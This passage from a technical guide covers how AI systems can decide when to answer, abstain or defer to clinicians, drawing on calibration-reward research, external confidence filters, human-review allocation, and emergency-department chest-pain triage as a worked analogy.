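Each part of the prompt helped. Without the payoffs, the model answered 76 percent of the questions, and 43 percent of its answers were wrong. Without the request for a confidence score, it answered only 25 percent and withheld many correct answers. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the full prompt also selected answers better than a confidence cut-off that released the same number, but for GPT-5 mini the cut-off was slightly better.

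Whether payoffs were given mattered much more than their sizes. If a correct answer scores 1, an error scores −1 and abstaining scores g, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above (1 + g)/2. The table compares this threshold with the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Answered, without the principles | Answered, with the principles |
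|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84.8% | not tested |
| 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 58.9% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% | 56.4% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 60.5% |

Introducing a small reward for abstaining had a large effect, but quadrupling it had almost none. With the principles in the prompt, the model answered slightly more often at a threshold of 90 percent than at 60. The penalty for an error also had little effect. When Zong and colleagues raised it from 1 to 100, the implied threshold rose from 70 to more than 99 percent, but about 42 percent of the answers were wrong in both cases (these prompts left out the principles). The model is commercial, so the pattern Moon found is not limited to small open models.

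The full prompt also did poorly under its own scoring rule. With a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, GPT-5 mini earned 4,823 points on the whole test, fewer than the 5,707 it would have earned by replying "I don't know" to every question.

### Rewards that make honest confidence the best policy

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, guessing costs nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes an alternative called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer along with its confidence q, between 0 and 1, and receives

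reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

Suppose the model's answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. If it states 60 percent confidence, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 100 percent, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20, and if it states 0 percent, the average is 0. In general, a model whose answer is right with probability p does best by stating q = p, which earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be right.

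*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this second property depends on the penalty having an upper limit. Another common measure of confidence, the logarithmic score, also rewards honesty, but its penalties can be arbitrarily large. With that score, a model that has a 50 percent chance of being right and says so would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Under the Brier version, the honest attempt earns 0.25 on average, which is more than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

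In the RLCR experiments, this reward improved calibration on familiar and new kinds of questions with little loss of accuracy, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. It also produced better confidence scores than separate classifiers trained to score finished answers.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same reward from thresholds. It starts with software that releases an answer whenever q is above a threshold t. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which again makes answering worthwhile above t. Averaged over every t from 0 to 1, a right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one −q², as in RLCR. A team can therefore train a model with this reward before choosing a threshold.

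Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained on math problems and then tested on harder ones and on SimpleQA. The table compares the trained model with GPT-5. The calibration error is a smoothed version of the ECE.

| | AUROC, hard math | Calibration error, hard math | AUROC, SimpleQA | Calibration error, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
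| GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.10 |

On hard math, the small model became much better than GPT-5 at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, although it solved only 40 percent of the problems to GPT-5's 68 percent. Part of the improvement carried over to factual questions, which it had not seen in training, and this supports Wu and colleagues' claim that calibration is a transferable skill. But the model got only 6 percent of the SimpleQA questions right, and its calibration error was 46 percentage points. Software that relied on its stated confidence without adjustment would release far too many wrong answers, so a team would still have to recalibrate the score on its own questions.

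### Training a model to follow stated thresholds

A more direct approach is to put a threshold in each training prompt, set the penalty for errors to match it, and let the model learn when to answer. Wu and colleagues tried this first, with thresholds drawn at random from 0 to 1. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it abstained too much even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

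Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 50 and 90 percent, then tested it at thresholds it had not been trained on. The model answered 31 percent of questions at the 50 percent threshold and 1 percent at 75 percent. At 30 percent it should have answered more than at 50 percent, but it answered only 17 percent. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64 percent of questions at the 30 percent threshold, 27 percent at 50 percent and 5 percent at 75 percent. At the new thresholds of 40 and 60 percent, it scored higher than it would have by always abstaining, but at 75 percent it did not.

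The first version's learned behavior was also fragile. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the share of questions it answered at the 75 percent threshold rose from 1 percent to more than 93 percent. The version trained on four thresholds had the same weakness. A nurse in a hurry who asks for a short reply could turn off such a threshold without knowing it existed.

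In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) ran 12 rounds of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, using four training recipes. They trained the model at thresholds of 60, 75 and 90 percent and tested it at 65 and 85 percent. Training led to far fewer errors than only stating the threshold in the prompt. But the differences between recipes varied so much from run to run that the researchers couldn't show that basing the reward on the stated threshold helped. Raising the threshold from 65 to 85 percent lowered the share of questions answered by about 2 percentage points, whether or not the reward depended on the threshold.

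They point to one possible cause. This kind of training compares several replies to the same question and strengthens the better ones. In their scoring, raising the threshold lowers the reward for every answer, right or wrong, by the same amount. If all the sampled replies are answers, the comparison is the same at any threshold, so the model can learn about the threshold only from questions where it sometimes abstains.

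Training may still work despite these failures. At a 75 percent threshold, which was not in its training data, Qwen2.5-7B trained with Moon's method scored higher than it would have by always abstaining, though this was a single training run. Moon also cites work in which models that were each trained for one fixed penalty did better than a filter when the penalty was high. A team that needs only one threshold has an easier problem than a team that wants to change the threshold later.

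### Filtering outside the model

With an external filter, the model always gives its best answer and isn't given the threshold. Separate software scores the answer, uses labelled examples to convert the score to a probability, and releases the answer only if that probability is above the threshold, t. Each answer's score is the same at every threshold, so raising t can't increase coverage. This may no longer hold if the team also mentions the threshold in the prompt, because the answers and their scores may then change with it.

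Moon built such a filter from P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. The study recalibrated P(True) on four-fifths of the questions and applied it to the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths so that no question influenced its own score. The table compares the filter with the "I abstain" prompt for the 12 small-model versions. Always abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses 1, 3 or 9 points depending on the threshold.

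| Threshold | Answered with the prompt | Answered with the filter | Score with the prompt | Score with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | −0.05 | 0.01 |

At 50 percent, the filter was better for all 12 versions. This seems to be mainly because it answered more questions, since P(True) was not clearly better at choosing which questions to answer when both methods answered the same number. At 75 percent, the difference could be due to chance. At 90 percent, the filter released so few answers that it scored barely higher than declining every question. A perfect filter would have scored 0.47 at all three thresholds, because the models answered nearly half of the questions correctly. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on improving the confidence score, which changing the threshold cannot do.

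The filter did worse when the labelled examples came from a different set of questions. Half of the questions were from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. When Moon calibrated the filter on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA at a threshold of 75 percent, it answered 29 percent of the questions and scored below both always abstaining and the "I abstain" prompt. When the filter was calibrated on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, it was too cautious, which did much less harm. It still beat the prompt at a threshold of 50 percent and did about as well at 75. A likely reason is that fewer answers are right on PopQA's obscure facts, which a score calibrated on TriviaQA doesn't reflect. The coverage guarantee held throughout, but it doesn't protect against releasing wrong answers.

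Terven and colleagues found the same problem with a different model and pair of tests. They compared a recalibrated P(True) filter with a learned selector, a copy of the model trained on 8,000 of its own answers to predict which were right. They calibrated both on 500 further labelled TriviaQA questions. The table shows averages across the 65 and 85 percent thresholds. NQ-Open is a set of factual questions that neither method had used.

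| | Answered, TriviaQA | Answers wrong, TriviaQA | Answered, NQ-Open | Answers wrong, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) filter | 20% | 23% | 11% | 64% |
| Learned selector | 31% | 15% | 10% | 43% |

On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than the P(True) filter, with fewer errors. Most of the extra answers came at the 85 percent threshold, where the filter released only 2 of 2,000. Training the selector three times took under two hours in total, compared with almost 24 hours for the 12 rounds of reinforcement learning. On NQ-Open, the selector still did better than the filter, but both scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. Automatic grading made the results look somewhat worse than they were because it marked some correct answers as wrong. Correcting the grades in a reviewed sample moved the selector's NQ-Open score closer to zero but not clearly above it.

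A few hundred labelled answers can be enough for recalibration. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 75 percent, Moon's filter scored −0.89 with no recalibration, −0.04 with 100 labelled answers, 0.02 with 200 and 0.04 with 2,540. A team moving to a new kind of question will probably gain far more from a few hundred labelled answers to those questions than from a large set from elsewhere.

### Choosing where to put the threshold

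The hospital's dosing assistant should start with a filter outside the model. The filter can look up a separate threshold for each drug in a table. The hospital can change these thresholds without retraining the model and can record which score led to each decision. However, it has to label a few hundred answers to its nurses' questions, run an extra query to score each draft, and repeat the labelling when the questions change.

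The prompt is still the right place for abstentions that don't depend on confidence, such as asking for a missing body weight. But if the prompt also encourages the model to abstain when it is unsure, the filter can't release the answers the model withholds. The hospital should therefore have the model ask for missing facts but otherwise give its best answer. People who use a chatbot directly have only the prompt. They can allow "I don't know" and ask for a confidence score, but they shouldn't expect the model to treat 75 and 95 percent differently.

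Training is worth the effort when a filter's confidence score ranks answers poorly and the team can modify a model. The results favor training the confidence score or a separate selector and keeping the threshold outside the model. Training the model to decide when to abstain makes more sense when there is a single threshold that will never change.

The team should compare whichever method it chooses with a policy of declining every question. If no method does better than that policy at the required threshold, the assistant isn't ready to answer those questions on its own.

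### Testing whether a model obeys the threshold

If a team states a threshold of 75 percent and the model abstains on 60 percent of the test questions, that result alone doesn't show that the model is applying the threshold. A model that abstains on the same 60 percent at every threshold would give the same result. The table shows two invented models, each tested on 1,000 questions at three thresholds. The scores use error penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

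| Stated threshold | Model A: right / wrong | Model A: score | Model B: right / wrong | Model B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 348 / 52 | 296 | 507 / 143 | 364 |
| 75% | 348 / 52 | 192 | 348 / 52 | 192 |
| 90% | 348 / 52 | −120 | 152 / 8 | 80 |

The two models behave identically at a threshold of 75 percent. Only the results at other thresholds show that Model B adjusts to the stated threshold and Model A does not. A good score at one threshold also isn't evidence that a model adjusts to the threshold. Moon found that OLMo 2 32B scored well above a policy of always abstaining at 75 percent, but it abstained slightly less often at 90 percent than at 50 percent.

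To run the test, the team asks the same few hundred questions at three or more thresholds, changing nothing else in the prompt. It first checks that the model answers fewer questions as the threshold rises, then counts the questions that the model declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one. Some of these reversals may be random, so the team should also run one threshold twice and count how many decisions change.

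A model could pass both checks by withholding more answers at random as the threshold rises. The team therefore also needs the model's best guess for each question it declined, as in I-CALM. If the withheld guesses are right as often as the released answers, the model is answering fewer questions without screening out the answers more likely to be wrong. If a model follows the threshold well, the answers it newly withholds when the threshold rises from 75 to 90 percent should be right between 75 and 90 percent of the time. In the table, Model B withheld 240 more answers at that step, and 196 of them (82 percent) were right.

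The team should then repeat the test with a harmless change of wording, such as a request for short replies, because such a change undid the training in Moon's study. The team also has to decide in advance what counts as abstaining. For one reasoning model in that study, a language model used as the grader counted 20 percent of the replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence counted 1 percent.

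## Give deferred cases a follow-up that can resolve them

A filter that holds back a doubtful draft helps the user only if the next step can establish whether the draft is right. Emergency departments have developed such a step for patients with chest pain and have published what happens to patients whose cases it doesn't resolve.

*High-sensitivity cardiac troponin and the early rule out of myocardial infarction* (Chapman and Mills, 2020) reports that as few as one in ten people who come to an emergency department with chest pain are having a heart attack. If the heart's electrical trace (ECG) doesn't settle the diagnosis, doctors measure troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and high-sensitivity tests can detect very small amounts of it. Under an algorithm from the European Society of Cardiology, doctors take one blood sample on arrival and usually another an hour later,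 then sort patients into three groups. The table shows the rules for a widely used Roche test, in nanograms per liter, and the share of 4,605 patients in each group at Heidelberg University Hospital, as reported in *Resolving the observe zone*.

| Group | Troponin result | Share of patients | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out | Below 5 if symptoms began over 3 hours ago, or below 12 with a change of less than 3 | 59% | Look for another cause, often as an outpatient |
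| Observation | Anything else | 21% | Third sample at 3 hours, often a heart ultrasound |
| Rule-in | At least 52, or a change of at least 5 | 20% | Admit and investigate |

The second troponin sample, taken an hour after the first, adds information by showing whether the level is changing. Troponin rises or falls during a heart attack, whereas a patient with long-standing heart disease may have a high but steady level. A language model asked the same question an hour later has no new information unless someone has added to the record.

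The algorithm saves time for patients in the clear groups. Chapman and Mills cite a randomized trial of 3,378 patients in which the emergency department discharged 45 percent of those on the one-hour pathway and 32 percent of those on standard care. Of the patients the pathway ruled out, 99.6 percent survived the next 30 days without a heart attack.

### The patients left under observation

The size of the middle group varies between hospitals, from 22 to 37 percent of patients across the studies that Chapman and Mills discuss. *Effectiveness of rapid rule-out strategy for acute coronary syndrome* found that nearly half of patients at an Asian emergency department fell into it. In *Machine learning for diagnosing non-ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction*, a model shrank the group left under observation to 23 percent of 1,915 patients, compared with 27 percent for the standard algorithm,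 but the share of rule-in results that were correct also fell, from 68 to 63 percent.

Fewer than 1 percent of patients in the observation group die or have a major heart problem within 30 days, but 8.1 percent do within a year, according to the meta-analysis behind Chapman and Mills's article. That one-year rate is close to the 10 percent in the rule-in group and about ten times the 0.8 percent in the rule-out group.

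Most of these patients are not having a heart attack. In *Identification of patients with suspected NSTE-ACS in the observe zone*, Yildirim, Reich and colleagues (2025) followed 961 of them from the same Heidelberg registry. Their median age was 74, 7.2 percent had a heart attack, and 5.1 percent died within a year. In *Resolving the observe zone*, the causes of death included heart failure, cancer and sepsis. A third troponin test can't detect cancer, so a doctor who has ruled out a heart attack still has to find out what is wrong.

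Different information helped decide who could safely leave the hospital. Yildirim and colleagues used a risk score based on facts such as age, blood pressure and kidney function. Of the 362 patients with a low score, 5 died within a year. Among the 218 who also had no abnormal result on several other blood tests, 1 did.

Anyone designing a follow-up, such as the third troponin test, has to choose whether it must settle every case. One set of criteria puts every patient in the rule-in or rule-out group. Among 212 Heidelberg patients with a third sample, it found 69 percent of the heart attacks and missed 11. Stricter criteria found 86 percent but left the diagnosis unclear for more than half of the patients. *Resolving the observe zone* cites an earlier study of 564 patients in which the criteria that settled every case missed 80 heart attacks. The stricter ones missed 1 but settled only about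 36 percent of cases. A follow-up therefore needs its own "still unclear" result and a plan for those who get it.

The follow-up also has to happen. Only 22 percent of Heidelberg's observation group had a third sample, because the guidelines at the time didn't require one. Of the group's 68 heart attacks, 32 were in patients without one. *Rapid risk stratification of acute coronary syndrome* found that when a British hospital introduced the one-hour repeat, the median wait for the second sample fell from over three hours, but only to 1 hour 22 minutes for patients with lower levels and 1 hour 59 minutes for those with higher ones. Fewer than 15 percent of the repeats showed a change large enough to move the patient to another risk category.

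### Repeating a test or changing it

Repeating a measurement reduces random error. If a machine reads a little high on one run and a little low on the next, the average of several runs is closer to the truth. Repetition doesn't reduce systematic error, which pushes every run in the same direction. Removing systematic error requires a different kind of test, such as a scan after an unclear liver score.

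Suppose a system runs the same question through a model five times and keeps the majority answer. If each attempt has a 70 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If that chance is 20 percent and the wrong attempts all give the same answer, the majority is right only 6 percent of the time. Repetition makes the result more likely to be the model's most common answer, which helps in the first case but makes a wrong answer look well supported in the second.

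Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed both effects in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. They had a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, question simulated patients, order tests and make a diagnosis. One patient had gallstones and an inflamed gallbladder. All five runs obtained the same ultrasound findings, but the first concluded that the patient had only a passing blockage, while the other four got the diagnosis right. For 599 patients with abdominal pain, the researchers used either a single run or the consensus of five to choose which half of the diagnoses to accept without review. About 10 of 300 accepted diagnoses were wrong with a single run, and 3 with the consensus.

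Running the model five times didn't help when the evidence was missing. The model had to name the tumor type of 181 patients with liver cancer from their hospital records. Of the 91 diagnoses that the system accepted, 1 was wrong. When the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions from the records, 5 were wrong, and when they removed all the imaging, 14 were. Several of these errors recurred across runs, so the follow-up in such cases should be to obtain the missing scan.

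In a third kind of failure, the model is wrong every time, but its answers vary. On a harder set of cases from many specialties, the model misdiagnosed 31 of 225 patients in all five runs, and for 23 of those it gave five different wrong diagnoses. One patient had tuberculosis of the nervous system. In three runs the model obtained a positive test for it and still named three other diseases, and in the other two it never ordered the test. The disagreement is a useful warning, but voting among these answers could not produce the right diagnosis.

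For the accepted half of these cases, replacing the small model with larger ones raised accuracy from 55 percent to 81 and 86 percent. Both were below the 95 percent the researchers required, so their protocol sent every case to a clinician.

Following up with a different test can also fail to resolve a case. *Bedside echocardiography in patients with suspected acute myocardial infarction without ST elevation* (Haller, Schock and colleagues, 2025) examined the heart ultrasound that guidelines suggest for the observation group. Of 1,079 such patients in Hamburg, 62 were having a heart attack. The ultrasound showed an abnormality in 29 of them and in 297 others. Weak heart function often has older causes, so an abnormal scan raised the probability of a heart attack only from 5.7 to 8.9 percent. A normal scan lowered it to 4.4 percent. Changes this small are rarely enough to alter what a doctor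 does.

The same problem arises in Alzheimer's testing, where a brain scan can settle an intermediate blood result but is expensive. Hale, Basche and colleagues (2025) tested whether cheaper information could predict the scan result in 137 people with intermediate blood results (*Predicting PET amyloid positivity in the intermediate plasma p-tau217 group*). Age alone predicted it with an AUROC of 0.59. Adding a genetic risk factor, body weight and a memory test raised the AUROC to 0.67, a difference that could be due to chance. Almost all participants had normal cognition, so the memory test had little impairment to detect.

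### Five follow-ups for a model's draft

The liver and gallbladder cases suggest choosing a language model's follow-up based on what the follow-up has that the first attempt lacked.

| Follow-up | What it adds | Errors it can remove | Errors it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model again | Another attempt | Slips that vary between attempts | Stable mistakes, missing facts |
| Search documents | Outside facts | Gaps in knowledge, outdated knowledge | Errors in the documents or in reading them |
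| Ask a second model | Different training | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Mistakes both models make |
| Ask the user | Facts about this case | Missing details | Facts the user gets wrong |
| Ask a person to review | Expertise, access to records and people | Many of the above | The reviewer's own mistakes |

Asking the same model again is the easiest follow-up to arrange but the most limited. The team can measure the limit by sampling five more answers to each of 50 questions whose draft answers it knows are wrong. If the same wrong answer is the most common one for 40 of the 50 questions, resampling can catch at most a fifth of the errors.

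A search adds facts, so it suits questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer. But it can also make a model repeat its remaining errors more consistently, as in the radiology experiment. A team should therefore measure confidence again after the search instead of assuming that a sourced answer is safe.

Models share many mistakes, so a second model may not provide an independent second opinion. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

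Suppose a second model checks 100 wrong drafts on questions with four options, and gets 50 of the questions wrong itself. If it chose among the three wrong options at random, it would confirm about 17 of the wrong drafts. At 60 percent agreement when both models are wrong, it would confirm 30.

A model used to judge finished answers may also favor its own. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had nine models mark answers that five models had given to 3,800 medical questions, and compared the marks with those of ten physicians. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as individual physicians did. But four of the five models that had answered the questions rated their own answers more favorably than judges from other model families did. Physicians abstained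 more often on questions they found difficult, whereas seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51 percent of answers, so a judge's verdict gives little indication of when a question is too hard for it. The models tested were mostly small or inexpensive, and stronger ones may do better. A team can reduce the bias by choosing a judge from another developer, but should still test it on drafts that the first model got wrong with high confidence.

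Some facts, such as a patient's weight, can come only from the user. A question is worth asking if at least one plausible reply would change what the system does. If the system's draft answer about a vitamin would be the same for any adult, asking for the user's weight only delays it. If a mistaken reply could do harm, such as when someone confuses pounds with kilograms, the system should repeat the figure back or check it against the record.

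Qiu and colleagues describe a way to tell when facts are missing. Before accepting a diagnosis, the system hides it and the model's reasoning, then prompts the model to judge only whether the collected evidence is sufficient to support a diagnosis. On 551 acute cases, the half with the highest scores on this question had correct diagnoses 98.9 percent of the time. Using five full runs gave the same accuracy but took about five times as much computation. The score didn't flag the first run's mistake about the gallbladder, because the evidence was sufficient and the model had misread it. A low score is therefore a reason to search or ask for more information, while an unstable interpretation is a reason to try again or use another reader.

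### Defer to a person who does better on the same cases

Human review is the usual last resort, but it improves a system only on cases where the person is right more often than the model. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system from Google researchers that applies this principle to medical images. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. From these it learns at which scores the AI has been more reliable and at which the clinician has, and it assigns new cases accordingly.

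On British breast-screening data, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25 percent compared with the standard two readers, without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by two-thirds. These results were calculated from old cases, and doctors in a live clinic may read cases differently when they see only those that are difficult for the AI.

Suppose the hospital applies the idea to its dosing assistant. A pharmacist answers a sample of questions without seeing the drafts, and the hospital grades both. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

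| Model's confidence | Model right | Pharmacist right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 45% | 55% | Neither; find a specialist |
| 60 to 80% | 70% | 94% | Pharmacist |
| 80 to 97% | 90% | 95% | Pharmacist, if time allows |
| Above 97% | 99% | 96% | Model |

In the first row, the questions the model answers poorly may be about rare drugs that the pharmacist doesn't know either. Her answers to these questions are better than the model's, but they would still fail a 90 percent threshold. In the last row, sending drafts to her would add errors if she replaced the model's correct answers with wrong ones.

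More recent methods often skip this comparison. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Qiu and colleagues set the same 95 percent target for every group of patients, regardless of how accurate clinicians are on each group. A fixed target is easier to apply, and it makes sense when a person has to take responsibility for the decision anyway. But reviewers do make mistakes, and the physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study agreed only moderately to substantially when marking the same answers, even with the reference answer in front of them (an average of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A team that can't run a full comparison should at least have two people independently review the same 100 drafts and see how often they disagree.

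### Escalate danger even when confidence is high

Besides the low-confidence cases discussed so far, some cases need a person even when the model's confidence is high, and sometimes because it is. For example, a patient may write that he has crushing chest pain, and the model may answer with 99 percent confidence that this could be a heart attack. That answer is probably right, but he needs an ambulance, and a reply in a chat window may not get him one.

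High confidence is also hard to verify for rare emergencies. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 messages to a clinic describe an emergency and the model misjudges half of them. Those 10 errors lower its overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so its confidence score could look almost perfectly calibrated even though it is wrong about half of the most important messages.

A test of a consumer product suggests that this can happen. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's health chatbot on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, and compared its advice on urgency with that of physicians. In 52 percent of the emergencies, the advice was not urgent enough. The chatbot recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes, or with breathing that was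 about to fail, to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice was also more likely to change if a friend or relative in the story played down the symptoms, usually towards less urgent care. The cases were written for the test, so the 52 percent is not an estimate of how often real users get bad advice, and later versions may do better. The result is still a strong reason not to use the chatbot's own judgment of urgency to decide whether a person sees the message.

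In the chest-pain pathway, hospitals use the troponin algorithm for patients whose ECG shows no sign of a blocked artery. Patients with clear signs of one go straight to treatment without waiting for a blood result. A clinic's software can similarly check messages against a written list of danger signs before using the AI's confidence score. This will produce false alarms. If the list flags 500 of the 10,000 messages and catches 19 of the 20 emergencies, about one flag in 26 is real. That may be acceptable for a possible heart attack, but staff who get too many false alarms start to dismiss them.

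Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, deals with this by interrupting clinicians only for the most serious concerns. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool based on GPT-4o that reads a clinician's notes during the visit. The tool shows green if it has found no problem and yellow for a concern that the clinician can open or ignore. Red signals a possible danger to the patient, and the clinician has to look at the alert before continuing, but still makes the decision.

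The study, in which OpenAI took part, covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, some with the tool and some without. Independent physicians reviewed 5,666 of the visits and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors where clinicians had the tool. Patients whose clinicians had the tool were not significantly more likely to report feeling better. The results support the tool as a whole, including its advice and the training clinicians got in using it, so they don't show how much the three colors contributed.

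For AI agents that act as well as answer, *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate layer of software that checks each action before it happens. The starting threshold is 90 percent confidence, with a higher one for irreversible or high-risk actions, such as changing a patient's medication, and a lower one for routine paperwork. A high-risk order remains a draft until a clinician signs it, whatever the model's confidence. The researchers have demonstrated parts of the system on old hospital records but have not tested it in live care.

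### When the middle range is larger than the staff

Suppose the hospital's assistant gets 1,000 questions a day and 300 drafts fall in the middle range. At four minutes each, reviewing them takes 20 hours. The pharmacists have eight hours left after urgent escalations, which is enough for 120 drafts.

The pharmacists can review only 120 of the 300 drafts each day, so the hospital has to choose which ones. If the system sends all 300 anyway, 180 are left over each day, and after five days the backlog is 900 drafts, or 60 hours of work. By then, most of the nurses waiting for those answers will have acted without them. If the pharmacists instead try to review all 300, they have 96 seconds per draft and will catch fewer errors.

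The system should choose which drafts to send for review by how much a review would improve the expected result. The table uses the values from the earlier dosing example, with an error penalty of 9, and assumes that a pharmacist passes 95 percent of correct drafts and catches 90 percent of wrong ones. Without a review, the system releases a draft if its chance of being correct is above 90 percent and otherwise declines to answer. The gain in the table is the average value of a draft with review minus its average value without review, before counting the pharmacist's time.

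| Chance of being right | Drafts per day | Gain from reviewing one |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 0.21 |
| 70% | 60 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 50 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 70 | 0.77 |
| 95% | 60 | 0.36 |

The best 120 to review are the drafts at 80 and 90 percent, which would gain a total of about 83. Reviewing drafts in order of arrival would gain about 56 on average. Starting with the least certain drafts, as many teams would by instinct, would gain only 36. The pharmacist would reject many of them, and the nurse would get no answer, just as if the system had declined.

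Muric and Minton work out the general version of this problem, which is how to choose two thresholds to get the most from a fixed amount of review. If every error counts the same and reviewers are perfect, the most valuable cases to review are those closest to 50 percent. In the dosing example, the most valuable cases are instead those at the answer threshold, 90 percent.

The hospital can raise the penalty for a check in the threshold formulas until the expected number of reviews fits. It can't rank a whole day's drafts first, because a nurse who asks at nine in the morning can't wait until evening to learn whether her question made the list. At the original penalty of 0.1, the system sends drafts between 54 and 98 percent to a pharmacist. At 0.5, the range narrows to between 76 and 93 percent, which includes the 120 best drafts in the table. The extra 0.4 accounts for the other drafts the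 pharmacist could be reviewing.

To set this cost, the hospital can sort a typical day's drafts from highest to lowest gain and set it just below the gain of the 120th. It should aim for somewhat fewer than 120 reviews a day, because a schedule with no slack falls behind when it gets busy. It should also recalculate the cost when staffing or the mix of questions changes.

The system declines the 120 drafts scored at 60 and 70 percent and releases the 60 scored at 95 percent without review. About 3 of those 60 will be wrong, and the hospital has to accept those errors knowingly or pay for more review. If pharmacists replaced wrong drafts with correct answers instead of only rejecting them, reviewing the low-scoring drafts would be more useful, but each would take longer than four minutes.

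Other follow-ups can reduce the demand for pharmacist review. If a calculation from the drug reference settles half of the 300 drafts, the remaining 150 need ten hours of review. The hospital would then have to recalculate the gains, because drafts that a calculation can't settle may also be harder for the pharmacists.

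## Word an uncertain result so that people act on it sensibly

While a nurse waits for a pharmacist to answer her question, she may act on the message on her screen. If it says "unable to confirm this dose", she may skip the dose because she thinks it is wrong, or give it because she thinks the message is a formality. Experiments with patients and clinicians show that an inconclusive result can lead to either reaction.

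### An inconclusive result changes what people do

Doctors screen men for prostate cancer by measuring PSA, a protein in the blood. Cancer can raise PSA levels, but so can a harmlessly enlarged prostate. I.M. Matters' *Emphasize potential prostate biopsy and cancer treatment outcomes* (2013) describes an experiment with 727 men aged 40 to 75. Researchers randomly assigned each man to imagine one of four situations, then asked whether he would have a biopsy, in which a doctor takes prostate samples with needles.

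| Imagined situation | Would have a biopsy |
|---|---|
| Normal PSA | 13% |
| No PSA test | 25% |
| Inconclusive PSA | 40% |
| Elevated PSA | 62% |

Sunita Sah, one of the researchers, explains in Health Imaging's *What can radiology do to curb investigation momentum?* that the inconclusive result gave no information about the likelihood of cancer. Men who got it had no more reason to want a biopsy than men who had no test, yet 40 percent of them wanted one, compared with 25 percent of the untested men. Sah calls this "investigation momentum" and attributes it mainly to a dislike of ambiguity and a growing commitment to resolving it.

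The men in the no-test group read only about biopsies, while the others also read about PSA tests, which could explain part of the difference. People may also overstate what they would do. I.M. Matters reports that among 25,208 veterans aged 65 or over with a PSA above 4.0, only 33 percent had a biopsy within five years. But even if the true effect is half what the experiment found, 1,000 inconclusive results would lead to 75 extra biopsies. At the veterans' complication rate of 5.6 percent, about four of those men would have a complication within a week.

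The evidence on worry is mixed. *Multicenter Prospective Cohort Study of the Diagnostic Yield and Patient Experience* surveyed people a median of four months after genetic testing for cancer risk. Those with a variant of uncertain significance reported more uncertainty than those with a negative result, but not significantly more distress. Eighty percent of patients wanted to know all their results, including any that doctors don't fully understand. But in *Searching for diagnostic certainty, governing risk*, a woman with migraines said that repeated inconclusive tests had exhausted her and worsened her anxiety. *‘I’m fishing really’*, a study of family doctors, also suggests that borderline results on blood tests for inflammation can make patients more anxious. These accounts show that such harm occurs, but they don't measure how often.

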